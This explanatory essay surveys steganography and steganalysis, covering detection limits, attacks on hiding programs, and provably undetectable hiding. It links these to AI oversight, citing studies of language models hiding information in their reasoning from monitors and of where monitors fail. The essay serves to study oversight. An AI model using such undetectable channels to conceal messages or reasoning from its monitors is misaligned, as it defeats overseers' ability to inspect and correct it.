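# Can weaker verifiers keep catching stronger generators? The evidence from steganalysis

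## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data, such as a photograph or a page of text, so that outsiders do not notice there is a message. Steganalysis is the detection of such messages. Since the mid-1990s, some researchers have written programs that hide data in digital files, others have built tests that detect the hidden data, and researchers have improved the programs in response. This work provides about thirty years of evidence on a contest between a generator, which produces something, and a verifier, which checks it.

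A similar contest has become a practical concern in AI safety. If generators keep improving, does the verifier's chance of catching them fall, stay the same or rise? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this question for AI models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treating the probability that an overseer succeeds as a function of how capable the two sides are. Such experiments are only a few years old, whereas steganalysis has a much longer record, along with theorems on when no verifier can succeed.

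### The prisoners' problem

People have hidden messages since antiquity. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) repeats Herodotus's story of a warning that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. The scientific literature begins in 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. They can exchange letters, but the warden reads every one, and if he finds anything in cipher or suspects a plan, he puts them both in solitary confinement. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

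Simmons had in mind a real case in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, to report such things as the number of missiles without revealing their location. The country hosting a sensor would insist on reading everything it sent. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how the sensor's owner could still cheat. The host uses a decryption key to check that each transmission contains only the agreed message. However, the owner secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of either one to the same correct message. The sensor can therefore use the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1, passing one bit per transmission without the host noticing. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting this channel could be as hard as breaking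 the cipher.

A cover is an object with nothing hidden in it, and a stego object is one that carries a hidden message. The prisoners share a key, a secret they agreed on before their arrest, which determines where and how the message is hidden. In *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, Böhme (2010) writes the system as two functions. Embed takes a message, a cover and the key, and returns a stego object. Extract takes the stego object and the key, and returns the message, so the recipient never needs the original cover. A passive warden only inspects the objects the prisoners exchange, while an active warden may also alter them.

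The payload is the amount of hidden information. A greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels, each usually stored as an eight-bit brightness value. A simple hiding program overwrites the last bit of every pixel with a bit of the message. This changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 256, which is too little for the eye to notice. The payload is 1 bit per pixel, or 32 kilobytes, an eighth of the file. Much less can be hidden securely. Böhme estimated in 2010 that even the best-known methods could not securely hide more than 1% of the size of the cover. For text, payload is usually measured in bits per token, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Many newer programs have a language model write the stego text from scratch, as Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*.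 The cover is then whatever the model would have written without a message to hide.

Researchers assume that the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this rule for cryptography in 1883. It is used because methods leak, and a system that depends on a secret method fails completely when they do. The rule applies less neatly to steganography, because the sender also chooses the cover, a freedom that Böhme points out has no direct counterpart in cryptography. Researchers must also limit what the warden knows, since a warden with the original photograph could compare the two files. He would miss a 20-bit message only if all 20 bits matched what was already there, a chance of about one in a million.

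The warden can have a good idea of what innocent letters look like. Anderson argued in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the contest depends on this. A perfect compression program would be a perfect model of innocent letters. The prisoners could encipher their plan, run the program in reverse on the result, and get a sensible letter that the warden would have to let through. He can do his job only because nobody has such a program. Both sides have imperfect models of innocent letters, and the prisoners are in danger if his is better than theirs.

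### How to score a detector

A false alarm is a cover that the detector flags as a stego object, and a miss is a stego object that it fails to flag. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Detection error is the average of the two error rates at the threshold that minimizes this average, and random guessing gives 50%. Böhme calls a hiding method broken once a detector beats random guessing, so even a detection error of 49% counts as a break.

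How low can the error go? The answer depends on how much the two kinds of object overlap. Let P₀(A) be the probability that a cover falls in some set A of possible objects, and P₁(A) the same probability for a stego object. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between P₁(A) and P₀(A) over all choices of A. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Now take any detector and let A be the set of objects it flags. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), its miss rate is 1 − P₁(A), and so

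detection error = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ − ½ [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

The last bracket cannot exceed TV, so no detector has an error below (1 − TV)/2. A detector reaches that limit if it flags exactly the objects that are more probable as stego objects than as covers. This is a classical result, which Xu (2026) applies to AI monitors in *The Oversight Gap*. The result assumes that covers and stego objects are equally common, and it holds regardless of the detector's computing power or how cleverly it is designed.

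An example with two outcomes makes the limit concrete. Suppose the warden can see only the last bit of one particular pixel. In photographs from the camera in question that bit is 0 in 60% of cases. An encrypted message looks like a run of coin tosses, so in stego objects the bit is 0 in 50% of cases. TV is therefore 0.1, and the lowest possible error is (1 − 0.1)/2, or 45%. With two outcomes there are only four fixed rules to try:

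| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag when the bit is 1 | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Flag when the bit is 0 | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Choosing among the rules at random only averages their errors. A cleverer warden with the same evidence does no better than 45%. He can improve only by seeing more of the image or more images.

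Detection error also treats the two kinds of object as equally common, so it can make a detector look more useful than it would be where messages are rare. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 carries a message, and that a detector catches 95% of those files with false alarms on 5% of the rest. Its detection error is only 5%. But in a collection of 10 million files, it flags 950 of the 1,000 that carry messages and 499,950 of the 9,999,000 that don't, so only about 1 flag in 527 is right. For even half the flags to be right at the same hit rate, false alarms would have to drop to about 1 innocent file in 10,500. According to the position paper *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, most published results in this field apply "in laboratory conditions", and a low detection error on a balanced test set is one such result.

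### Three meanings of "weaker"

A verifier can be weaker than a generator in computing power, skill or knowledge. A verifier with too little computing power may have a test that would settle the matter but be unable to run it. A verifier with too little skill has the evidence and the time but lacks the ability to use them well. A verifier with too little knowledge lacks information that the generator has, such as a key, a source document or an accurate account of what innocent objects look like.

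The warden in steganography is weaker mainly in knowledge, because he does not have the key. He may well have more computing power than the prisoners, and he probably needs it, since in a usable hiding system embedding and extracting take little computation and reliable detection takes a lot. He may also have more time. Anderson and Petitcolas worried about a pirate in 2047 who uses that year's technology to strip a copyright mark from a 1997 recording.

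Experiments with AI judges vary in which weakness they study. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used some tasks in which the judge lacked knowledge because it could not see an article that the stronger models had read. In other tasks, everyone saw the same question and the judge was a less able model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) likewise distinguishes "information asymmetric" from "capability asymmetric" set-ups. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the stronger side no privileged access to the right answers. Their judges were either models that rank lower on general benchmarks or people with no expertise in the subject, and they acknowledge that this is a limited measure of the gap between the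 judges and the stronger side. A method that helps a judge who has not read the article may not help one who has read it but cannot follow the argument.

Xu's experiment shows how much these weaknesses can differ. An AI assistant serves several customers, and a monitor reads one exchange in which a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant supplies one. The monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to somebody else. In one version, the leaked address looks just like the user's own. TV is then 0, and all nine language models that Xu tested scored about 50%, the best possible score. In another version, the leaked value is of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of an address. TV is then 1, and a 20-line program gets every case right, but the models averaged 60.9%. They had the evidence and could do the check, but mostly did not do it unprompted.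 In a comparison where Xu told them what to look for, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the shortfall may be out of date. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect.

### Where AI oversight comes in

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the attempt to supervise AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Developers now train models partly on human judgments of their answers, which works only if those judgments are accurate. Proposed remedies help the supervisor, for example through a debate between two strong models in front of a weaker judge, or a chain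 in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. All of them need a weaker verifier to keep up with a stronger generator, even though training can reward the generator for exploiting the verifier's blind spots. These methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

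Steganalysis differs from oversight in one major way. A steganalyst looks for hidden content, and a stego photograph may have nothing wrong with it except that it carries a message. An overseer mostly looks for wrong or harmful content, such as a false step in a proof or a flaw in a program, which is visible to anyone able to recognise it.

In one respect this makes the overseer's position better. If an AI system claims that two numbers are the factors of a larger one, the overseer can multiply them to check. For a given question of this kind, right and wrong answers never coincide, so TV is 1 and the lower limit on error is zero. Any remaining errors come from the verifier's lack of computing power, skill or knowledge, which help can in principle make up for. A hider, by contrast, can aim to bring TV down to 0, at which point such help is useless. It is also useless in some oversight tasks.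 Xu's monitor, however able, could not have recognised from a single exchange that a plausible address was another customer's. It needed different evidence, such as the stored record.

In another respect the steganalyst is better off, because he can usually collect photographs with no hidden message and learn what they look like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) consider a case that combines the two problems, in which a language model hides information in its own written reasoning. The classical tests would apply directly if the overseer had a sample of reasoning with nothing hidden in it to compare against. But to assemble that sample, the overseer would already have to know which pieces of reasoning hide nothing, which is what the test is meant to determine.

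## Early hiding programs and the tests that exposed them, 1996 to 2005

By the late 1990s anyone could download a program that hid a file inside a picture. S-Tools, Steganos and Hide4PGP did this for ordinary bitmaps. JSteg, by Derek Upham, was the first publicly available program to do it for JPEG, the compressed format of most photographs on the web. The resulting pictures looked unaltered. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) includes two copies of a photograph side by side, one containing the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*. A reader cannot tell which is which, but simple counting can often distinguish such copies.

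### Counting pairs of values

Most of these programs overwrote the last bits of pixel values, a method called least-significant-bit (LSB) replacement. Overwriting the last bit can turn 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, but never 101 into 102, because that bit only distinguishes an even number from the odd number just above it. The 256 brightness levels therefore form 128 pairs, and hiding a message moves pixels only within their pair.

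Suppose an image has 140 pixels at level 100 and 60 at level 101, and a program writes encrypted message bits, which are 0 and 1 equally often, into half of all pixels. It overwrites 70 of the pixels at 100, changing about 35 of them to 101, and 30 of the pixels at 101, changing about 15 of them to 100. The new counts are about 140 − 35 + 15 = 120 and 60 − 15 + 35 = 80. If every pixel carries a message bit, both counts end up near 100. In general, a payload of q bits per pixel multiplies the gap between the two counts by about 1 − q. There is no reason to expect a photograph to contain equal numbers of pixels at 100 and 101, at 102 and 103, and so on for every pair.

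Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, a paper for a 1999 workshop, turned this into a test. Hiding leaves the total of each pair unchanged, so the warden can work out from the suspect image alone what a completely overwritten image would look like. Each count would be half of its pair's total. He then measures how far the real counts are from that expectation, using the standard chi-square formula:

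χ² = sum over all pairs of (count of the even value − half the pair's total)² ÷ (half the pair's total).

For the pair in the example, the figures are:

| Payload (bits per pixel) | Pixels at 100 | Pixels at 101 | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 60 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

These are averages. In a real image with a full payload, chance would move the first count about 7 away from 100, which adds roughly 0.5 to the total. A small total is the warning sign here, unlike in most uses of chi-square, because it means the pairs are suspiciously even. The test converts the total into a probability, which is close to 1 when the counts look fully overwritten and close to 0 for a typical cover.

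The same test works on JPEG files. A JPEG file divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores 64 rounded numbers for each block, called coefficients, which describe how strongly the brightness varies at coarser and finer scales. JSteg overwrites the last bits of these coefficients in order from the start of the file, which evens out pairs of coefficient values in the same way that overwriting the last bits of pixels evens out pairs of pixel values. The warden tests a small sample from the start of the file, then larger and larger ones. The probability stays high while the sample contains only message data and drops once it extends past the message, so he also learns roughly how long the message is.

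A hider can weaken this test by scattering the message. If the message occupies a random 5% of the pixels, the counts of 140 and 60 change only to 138 and 62, and the warden does not know the original counts.

### Estimating the length of a scattered message

*Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001) introduced RS analysis, which finds scattered messages by comparing adjacent pixels. The chi-square test ignores which pixels are adjacent. RS analysis measures the roughness of small groups of adjacent pixels by adding up the differences between neighbours. It then alters some pixels in each group and checks whether the group becomes rougher ("regular") or smoother ("singular").

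The method alters pixel values in two ways. One swaps values within the pairs that LSB replacement uses, such as 100 and 101. The other swaps values across those pairs, such as 99 with 100 and 101 with 102. In an untouched photograph, both add a little noise, which usually makes groups rougher. They do so about equally often, because nothing in a photograph distinguishes pairs that begin with an even number from pairs that begin with an odd one.

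A hidden message upsets this balance. Three pixels with the values 100, 100 and 100 have a roughness of 0. If a message bit changes the middle pixel to 101, the roughness rises to 2. Swapping that pixel within its pair then returns it to 100 and the roughness to 0, while swapping it across pairs changes it to 102 and raises the roughness to 4. As the payload grows, swaps within pairs come to smooth groups as often as they roughen them, while swaps across pairs roughen groups even more often than before.

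The warden can estimate the payload from the size of the imbalance. He counts regular and singular groups in the suspect image, flips the last bit of every pixel, and counts again. From these counts he works out the curves that describe how the counts change as more bits are flipped. He follows the curves back to the point where the two alterations are in balance, as they would be in an image with no message, and the distance back gives the estimated message length. He doesn't need the original photograph or a collection of examples to learn from.

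RS analysis often estimated the share of flipped bits very closely. Fridrich and colleagues hid a message filling 5% of the capacity of a 1024 by 744 colour photograph, using Steganos, S-Tools and Hide4PGP in turn. The programs flipped between 2.43% and 2.49% of the last bits in each colour channel, since about half of all message bits match what is already there. RS analysis gave estimates between 2.41% and 2.85%. It did worse on a small scanned photograph, where it estimated that about 2.5% of the bits in each channel were flipped when nothing was hidden. It was also less accurate on noisy images. On 331 greyscale images with no hidden message, the false readings had a standard deviation of 0.5%.

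Fridrich and colleagues estimated that, in high-quality photographs, RS analysis would miss only messages shorter than 0.005 bits per pixel. At that limit, a 512 by 512 image could hold about 164 bytes, or a few lines of text, instead of 32 kilobytes. RS analysis therefore didn't stop LSB replacement altogether, but a careful user could send only about 1/200 as much without being detected.

### OutGuess restores the histogram

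Niels Provos, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, wrote OutGuess, a program that hid data in the last bits of JPEG coefficients. It used a secret key to scatter the message over the whole file, so the original chi-square test did not detect it. In *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis*, Provos (2001) first showed how to detect his own program. He slid a sample of fixed size across the image, whereas the original test used a sample that grew from the start of the file. In an image with a scattered message, some positions happened to contain enough altered coefficients to trigger the test.

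He then repaired the flaw. OutGuess used at most half of the available coefficients for the message, so it could use others to offset the changes. Whenever hiding a bit raised a coefficient from an even value to the next odd one, the program looked for an unused coefficient with that odd value and lowered it to the even one. If every change is matched, the histogram (the count of how often each value occurs) ends up unchanged, and no test based only on those counts can detect a difference.

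The repair has a limit, which Provos worked out in advance for each image. In the pair with 140 and 60 occurrences, using half of the coefficients for message bits shifts the counts to about 120 and 80, so the program has to move 20 coefficients back. It can do this because 30 coefficients at the rarer value are unused. At 60% use, it has to move 24 back and has exactly 24 unused. Above 60%, it has too few. In general, the usable share is at most twice the rarer count divided by the pair's total.

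In an earlier attempt at repair, Provos had tried to preserve only the overall balance of 0s and 1s in the last bits, matching each change from 0 to 1 with a nearby change from 1 to 0. This kept the balance but left the histogram more distorted than before. Using the full correction, he hid the *Snark* chapter, about 14,700 bits after compression, in photographs he had taken around Ann Arbor. His sliding test detected the message in an uncorrected image but not in the corrected version. He acknowledged that the coefficients might have statistical properties he did not know about.

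Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea exploited one of these in 2002. JPEG compresses each 8 by 8 block separately, so altering coefficients changes neighbouring blocks in ways that do not match, which enlarges the brightness jumps at the borders between them. The corrections that restore the histogram also alter coefficients, so they add to the jumps. The total size of the jumps, which the researchers called blockiness, rises steeply when a program hides a message in an image that has none, and less steeply when the image already contains one.

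To use this, the warden needs to know how steep the rise would be for the empty original, which he does not have, but he can build a substitute. He decompresses the suspect image, trims it by four pixels, and compresses it again with the same settings. Four pixels is half a block, so the new blocks straddle the old borders, and the result is statistically close to the original cover. He then uses OutGuess to embed a maximum-length message in both the suspect image and the substitute, and embeds another in the filled substitute to see how an already full image behaves. Suppose that blockiness rises by 1,000 units for the empty substitute, 400 for the full one and 850 for the suspect. The estimated payload is then (1,000 − 850) ÷ (1,000 − 400), or 25% of the maximum. On 70 images, 24 of which contained messages, the error in the estimated length averaged −0.48% with a spread of about 6%.

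### F5 avoids the pairs

Andreas Westfeld, who helped develop the chi-square attack, also built a hiding program called F5, presented in 2001. When a coefficient has the wrong last bit, F5 moves it one step towards zero instead of overwriting the bit, so 3 becomes 2, 2 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1. Values therefore no longer swap within closed pairs, and the effect that the chi-square test measures does not appear.

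F5 also makes fewer changes, using a technique called matrix encoding. In its smallest useful version, three coefficients carry two message bits. The recipient reads the first bit by checking whether the last bits of coefficients 1 and 3 differ, and the second by checking whether those of coefficients 2 and 3 differ. If both readings are already right, F5 changes nothing. If only the first is wrong, it changes coefficient 1; if only the second is wrong, it changes coefficient 2; and if both are wrong, it changes coefficient 3, which corrects both. It therefore makes a change three times out of four and hides 2.67 bits per change, compared with 2 for plain overwriting. Seven coefficients can carry three bits, at 3.43 bits per change. Both versions carry fewer bits per coefficient than plain overwriting, so an image can hold less hidden data.

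But moving values towards zero leaves a trace, because zeros become more common and large values rarer. The recipient skips zeros when reading, so whenever F5 turns a 1 into a 0 it has to hide the same bits again using another coefficient, which strengthens the effect. To detect the surplus of zeros, the warden needs to know roughly how many the original had, and he can estimate this from the cropped copy. *Steganalysis of JPEG Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea, 2003) compared the histogram of the suspect image with that of its cropped and recompressed copy. Suppose that in the copy 1,000 coefficients are 0, 400 have size 1 and 200 have size 2. If F5 had changed 10% of the nonzero coefficients, 40 of size 1 would have become 0 and 20 of size 2 would have become 1. The suspect image should then have 1,040 zeros and 380 coefficients of size 1. The warden looks for the percentage of changes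 that best fits the counts in the suspect image.

There was less evidence for this attack than for RS analysis, since its inventors had tried it on only 20 images. Provos and his colleague Peter Honeyman later wrote their own version and ran it on 500 covers and 500 stego images. Detection was complicated because F5 recompresses photographs that are often already JPEG files, and compressing an image twice also shifts the histogram. When both sets had been compressed twice, the detector could tell them apart, but with a fairly high false-alarm rate.

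### Why one overlooked statistic was enough

OutGuess and F5 each passed the test they were designed to pass but failed a different one. The same happened to other programs. *Hide* was designed to resist the chi-square test and visual inspection, but Westfeld detected it by examining the three colour components of each pixel together, which revealed too many nearly identical colours. He also detected payloads as small as 0.001% in MP3 music files, from irregularities in the sizes of the data blocks. *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* (2004) describes a "recurrent alternation" of better hiding methods and successful attacks, then attacks another scheme built to overcome histogram tests.

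A hider had to preserve every property of a photograph that anyone might later measure, including properties nobody had yet thought of, while a detector needed only one property that hiding changed by more than it normally varies between photographs. The detector also did not have to be good at hiding data. Fridrich's group, for example, broke F5 without building a better version of it. Knowing about hiding did help the group find its tests, since RS analysis grew out of its own work on reversible data hiding, but running a finished test did not require that knowledge.

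Conditions also favoured detection. Researchers had the hiding programs, and the attack on OutGuess ran OutGuess as one of its steps. The programs stayed fixed after release, and researchers could study them for months. The tests published before the 2002 attack could not detect messages hidden with the corrected OutGuess, but a warden who had kept the images could use the new attack on them later.

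A small change in the hiding rule could also undo much of the detectors' progress. LSB matching hides as much data as LSB replacement, but when a pixel's last bit needs to change, it adds or subtracts 1 at random. A pixel at 101 can become 100 or 102, which removes the closed pairs that both the chi-square test and RS analysis depend on. Ker (2005), in *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images*, reported that LSB matching had proved much harder to detect than LSB replacement. An existing method based on the shape of the histogram worked for colour images but not for greyscale ones. Ker made the method far more reliable by comparing the image with a shrunken copy of itself and by counting the values of adjacent pixels in pairs. As with the cropped JPEG copies, detection improved because the suspect image was used to make a better estimate of the original.

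### A search through millions of internet images

These results came from images that researchers had prepared themselves. Provos and Honeyman tested detection on images whose history nobody knew. In early 2001, American news outlets had reported that terrorists were passing messages in pictures on the internet, and one report named the auction sites eBay and Amazon. None of the reports gave evidence that others could check.

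A program called Crawl downloaded JPEG images of between 20 and 400 kilobytes linked to eBay auctions. Stegdetect then checked them for messages hidden with JSteg, JPHide or the older, uncorrected version of OutGuess, using a version of the chi-square test adapted to each program. A positive result shows only that a message is likely, so a third program, Stegbreak, tried to extract one by guessing the password from a large dictionary. JPHide stores a check value that lets Stegbreak recognise the right password. To test the system, the researchers added images in which they had hidden messages themselves.

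Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 of two million images, some 15,000 of them for JPHide. Stegbreak, running on 60 computers, processed all 15,000 and found the passwords of the planted images but no genuine message. The two researchers later added a million images from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups. Stegdetect flagged these at a similar rate, and a search with a larger dictionary of possible passwords still found no genuine message.

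Most of the flags were probably false alarms, as expected when messages are rare, but there were more of them than the calibration had suggested. Provos and Honeyman had calibrated Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs straight from a digital camera and had seen no false alarms. At the rate of flags on eBay, they should have seen about 13. Stegdetect was therefore much less reliable on the images it was meant for. The auction images were often of much lower quality than the camera photographs, and drawings and pictures with plain backgrounds also set off the tests.

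The search confirmed no hidden messages, which allows a rough estimate of how many JPHide messages the eBay sample could have contained. In calibration, Stegdetect missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide images, and an earlier study of passwords had found nearly a quarter of them open to dictionary attack. At the worst miss rate, the search would confirm about 40% × 25%, or one message in ten. If 30 of the eBay images had carried such messages, the chance of confirming none would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The sample therefore probably contained no more than a few dozen JPHide messages, unless users hid much shorter messages or chose much better passwords than this assumes.

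The search provides much weaker evidence about other programs. The older version of OutGuess stores so little checkable information that Stegbreak found plausible passwords for every image. Stegbreak therefore could neither confirm nor dismiss the roughly 2,000 images flagged for that program. Stegdetect could not detect the corrected version of OutGuess and did not test for F5. In their 2001 report, Provos and Honeyman thought it most likely that there was no significant use of steganography on the internet. By 2003, they also allowed that they might have been looking in the wrong place.

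## Proofs that a hidden message can be undetectable, 1998 to 2009

The early detectors succeeded because every hiding program disturbed some statistic that its author had not protected. If a sender could preserve all statistics, the warden would have no difference to measure. Between 1998 and 2009, cryptographers showed when this is possible, what the sender needs and how much work it takes.

### A limit that applies to every detector

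Christian Cachin, a cryptographer, treated the warden's task as a standard problem in statistics, in which an observer sees an object and has to decide which of two distributions it came from. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper he first presented in 1998, measured security by the KL divergence between the distribution of covers, P₀, and that of stego objects, P₁:

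D = sum over all objects x of P₀(x) × log₂ [P₀(x) ÷ P₁(x)].

The logarithm measures how strong the evidence is that an object is a cover. An object four times as common among covers as among stego objects counts for 2 bits, and one equally common in both counts for 0. D is the average of this logarithm over covers, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier camera example, where the bit was 0 in 60% of covers and 50% of stego objects, D = 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8, or about 0.029 bits.

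Cachin proved that if D is at most e bits, a warden who never raises a false alarm misses a stego object with probability at least 2^(−e). He misses at least 98% of the time when e = 0.029 and at least half the time when e = 1, but the guaranteed minimum falls to only about 0.1% when e = 10.

The proof uses the fact that no computation on an object can increase the divergence. The warden computes his verdict from the object, so the divergence between his verdicts on covers and on stego objects is also at most e. If he never raises a false alarm, his verdict on a cover is always "innocent". On a stego object it is "innocent" with probability m, his miss rate. The divergence between the verdicts is therefore log₂(1/m). This is at most e, so m is at least 2^(−e).

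Some wardens reach this limit. Suppose that half of all stego objects have a feature that never occurs in covers, while the other half look just like covers. Every cover is then twice as common among covers as among stego objects, so D is 1 bit. A warden who flags the feature misses half of the stego objects, and no warden without false alarms can do better.

A warden who tolerates some false alarms faces a similar limit. With a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate m,

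a × log₂ [a ÷ (1 − m)] + (1 − a) × log₂ [(1 − a) ÷ m] ≤ e.

In the camera example, a warden who accepts false alarms on 5% of covers can catch at most about 11% of stego objects. He does better with more images because the divergence adds up over independent observations. After 100 such images, the divergence reaches 2.9 bits, and the guaranteed minimum miss rate for a warden without false alarms falls from 98% to 13%.

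When e = 0, TV is also 0, so without the key every detector has an error of 50%, however powerful it is and however many images the warden has.

Cachin also described a way to reach this point. The sender sorts all possible covers into two groups, each with a total probability of one half. She and the recipient share a key bit, chosen by a coin toss, that determines which group stands for 0 and which for 1. To send a bit, she picks a cover at random from the matching group, with the covers in their natural proportions. The warden does not know the key bit, so to him each group is equally likely, as it would be if she had nothing to hide. If the two groups differ in probability by d, the divergence is at most d² ÷ ln 2. For groups of 60% and 40%, this limit is 0.058 bits, and the actual divergence is 0.029 bits, as in the camera example.

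A warden can sometimes detect a hidden message even if the sender encrypts it and changes very little of the cover. Cachin gave the example of covers that are random strings of bits with an even number of 1s. The sender encrypts a one-bit message, puts the result in the first position, and adjusts the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. She has changed at most two bits, and the warden can learn nothing about the content of the message. But he can detect the message every time by counting the 1s.

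The theorem's usefulness also depends on how accurately the covers are described. If innocent letters were strings of random bits, the prisoners could encrypt their plan with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) and nobody could detect it. But as Cachin remarked, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". His own method of sorting covers requires the sender to know the probabilities of real photographs or letters, which she had no way to find out.

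### Choosing among innocent documents

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, found a method that works without this knowledge. *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) assumes only that the sender can draw samples of what she might innocently have sent. It also replaces Cachin's warden, who has unlimited computing power, with one who can carry out only feasible computations.

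They defined security through a game. The warden knows the hiding program and can draw as many innocent documents as he likes. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues also let him look up the exact probability of any document. He then receives a box that contains either the hiding program with a random key or a source of innocent documents, and he has to guess which after giving it secret messages of his choice. For each message, either kind of box returns documents of the same total length.

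The warden's advantage is the difference between the probability that he answers "hidden" when the box hides messages and the probability that he gives the same answer when it does not. An advantage of 2 percentage points corresponds to a detection error of 49%. The system is secure if every feasible warden has a negligible advantage, which shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as the key grows.

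The hiding program uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible document. Anyone with the key can compute these values quickly, but to anyone else they look like coin tosses. To send a 1, the sender draws innocent documents until she gets one whose value is 1, then sends it. The recipient applies the same function to the document he receives, and the result is the bit. Both sides keep a counter, which need not be secret, so that the function assigns fresh values for each bit.

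The early detectors broke OutGuess and F5, which altered a photograph and then tried to limit the damage. Here the sender alters nothing. She encodes the message by choosing among documents that she might have sent anyway.

The choice itself can still leave a trace, and the first published proof did not account for this. Suppose there are only three possible greetings, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the sender keeps drawing until she finds one with the right value. When only the rarest greeting has that value, she always sends it. Averaged over the eight ways the function can assign values to the three greetings, the rarest one appears about 26% of the time instead of 20%, so a warden who counts greetings would eventually notice.

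Hopper and colleagues corrected this by limiting the sender to two draws. If the first document has the wrong value, she sends the second one, whatever its value. This sometimes transmits the wrong bit, but it removes the distortion. With truly random values, the first document has the right value with probability one half, whichever document it is. The probability that the sender transmits a particular document d is therefore

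½ × P₀(d) + ½ × P₀(d) = P₀(d),

where the first term covers the cases in which she sends her first draw and the second term those in which she sends her second. This is exactly the probability that d would have had without a message.

The drawback is that the recipient reads the right bit only about three times in four, even if documents almost never repeat. The first draw matches the bit half the time, and the second draw matches it in another quarter of cases. The sender therefore has to use an error-correcting code, and at this error rate she needs at least five documents for every bit of the message.

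### Why a successful detector would break the keyed function

The calculation above assumes truly random values, but the sender uses a keyed function whose output only looks random. The rest of the proof shows that the warden cannot exploit the difference unless he can break the keyed function.

Suppose a warden could detect the hidden messages. An attacker trying to break the keyed function has a box that returns either the function's values under an unknown key or truly random values, and he must determine which. He runs the hiding program, taking every value it needs from the box, then passes the resulting documents to the warden and gives the warden's verdict as his answer.

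The warden sees real stego documents if the box contains the keyed function, and documents with exactly the innocent distribution if it contains random values. The attacker therefore distinguishes the two boxes exactly as well as the warden distinguishes stego documents from covers, and with little extra computation. If no feasible attack on the keyed function has an advantage above one in a billion, no feasible warden does either. This guarantee covers even feasible tests that nobody has yet invented, whereas Provos could restore only the statistics he knew about.

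The proof does not cover a warden with unlimited computing power. Such a warden could choose a message that takes 10,000 documents to send and then try every possible key. The right key would give the expected value for about three documents in four, while wrong keys would do so for about half. A 128-bit key, however, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

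Earlier work in cryptography had shown how to build a good keyed function, called a pseudorandom function, from any one-way function. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product appears to be hard. Secure hiding therefore needs no assumption beyond the one that ordinary encryption relies on, which is that one-way functions exist.

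Hopper and colleagues also argued for the converse, that secure hiding requires one-way functions. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) later showed that this does not hold in general. One-way functions are enough for secure hiding, but hiding may be possible without them. Hopper and colleagues based their argument on a message longer than the key. Anyone with the key can work out the message from the stego documents, so the documents and the message together contain less true randomness than innocent documents paired with an unrelated message. Yet no feasible test can tell the two pairs apart. They argued that a program that imitates randomness this way can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, and hence a one-way function.

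### What the sender needs

The sender and the recipient need a shared key, which is the only thing the warden lacks in the game. *Public-Key Steganography* points out that hiding is impossible without a shared secret in Cachin's setting, where the warden has unlimited computing power. Against a warden with limited computing power, they can use public-key encryption instead of a shared key. The recipient publishes a key for writing messages and keeps the key for reading them secret. The encrypted message must look like random bits, which not every public-key system ensures.

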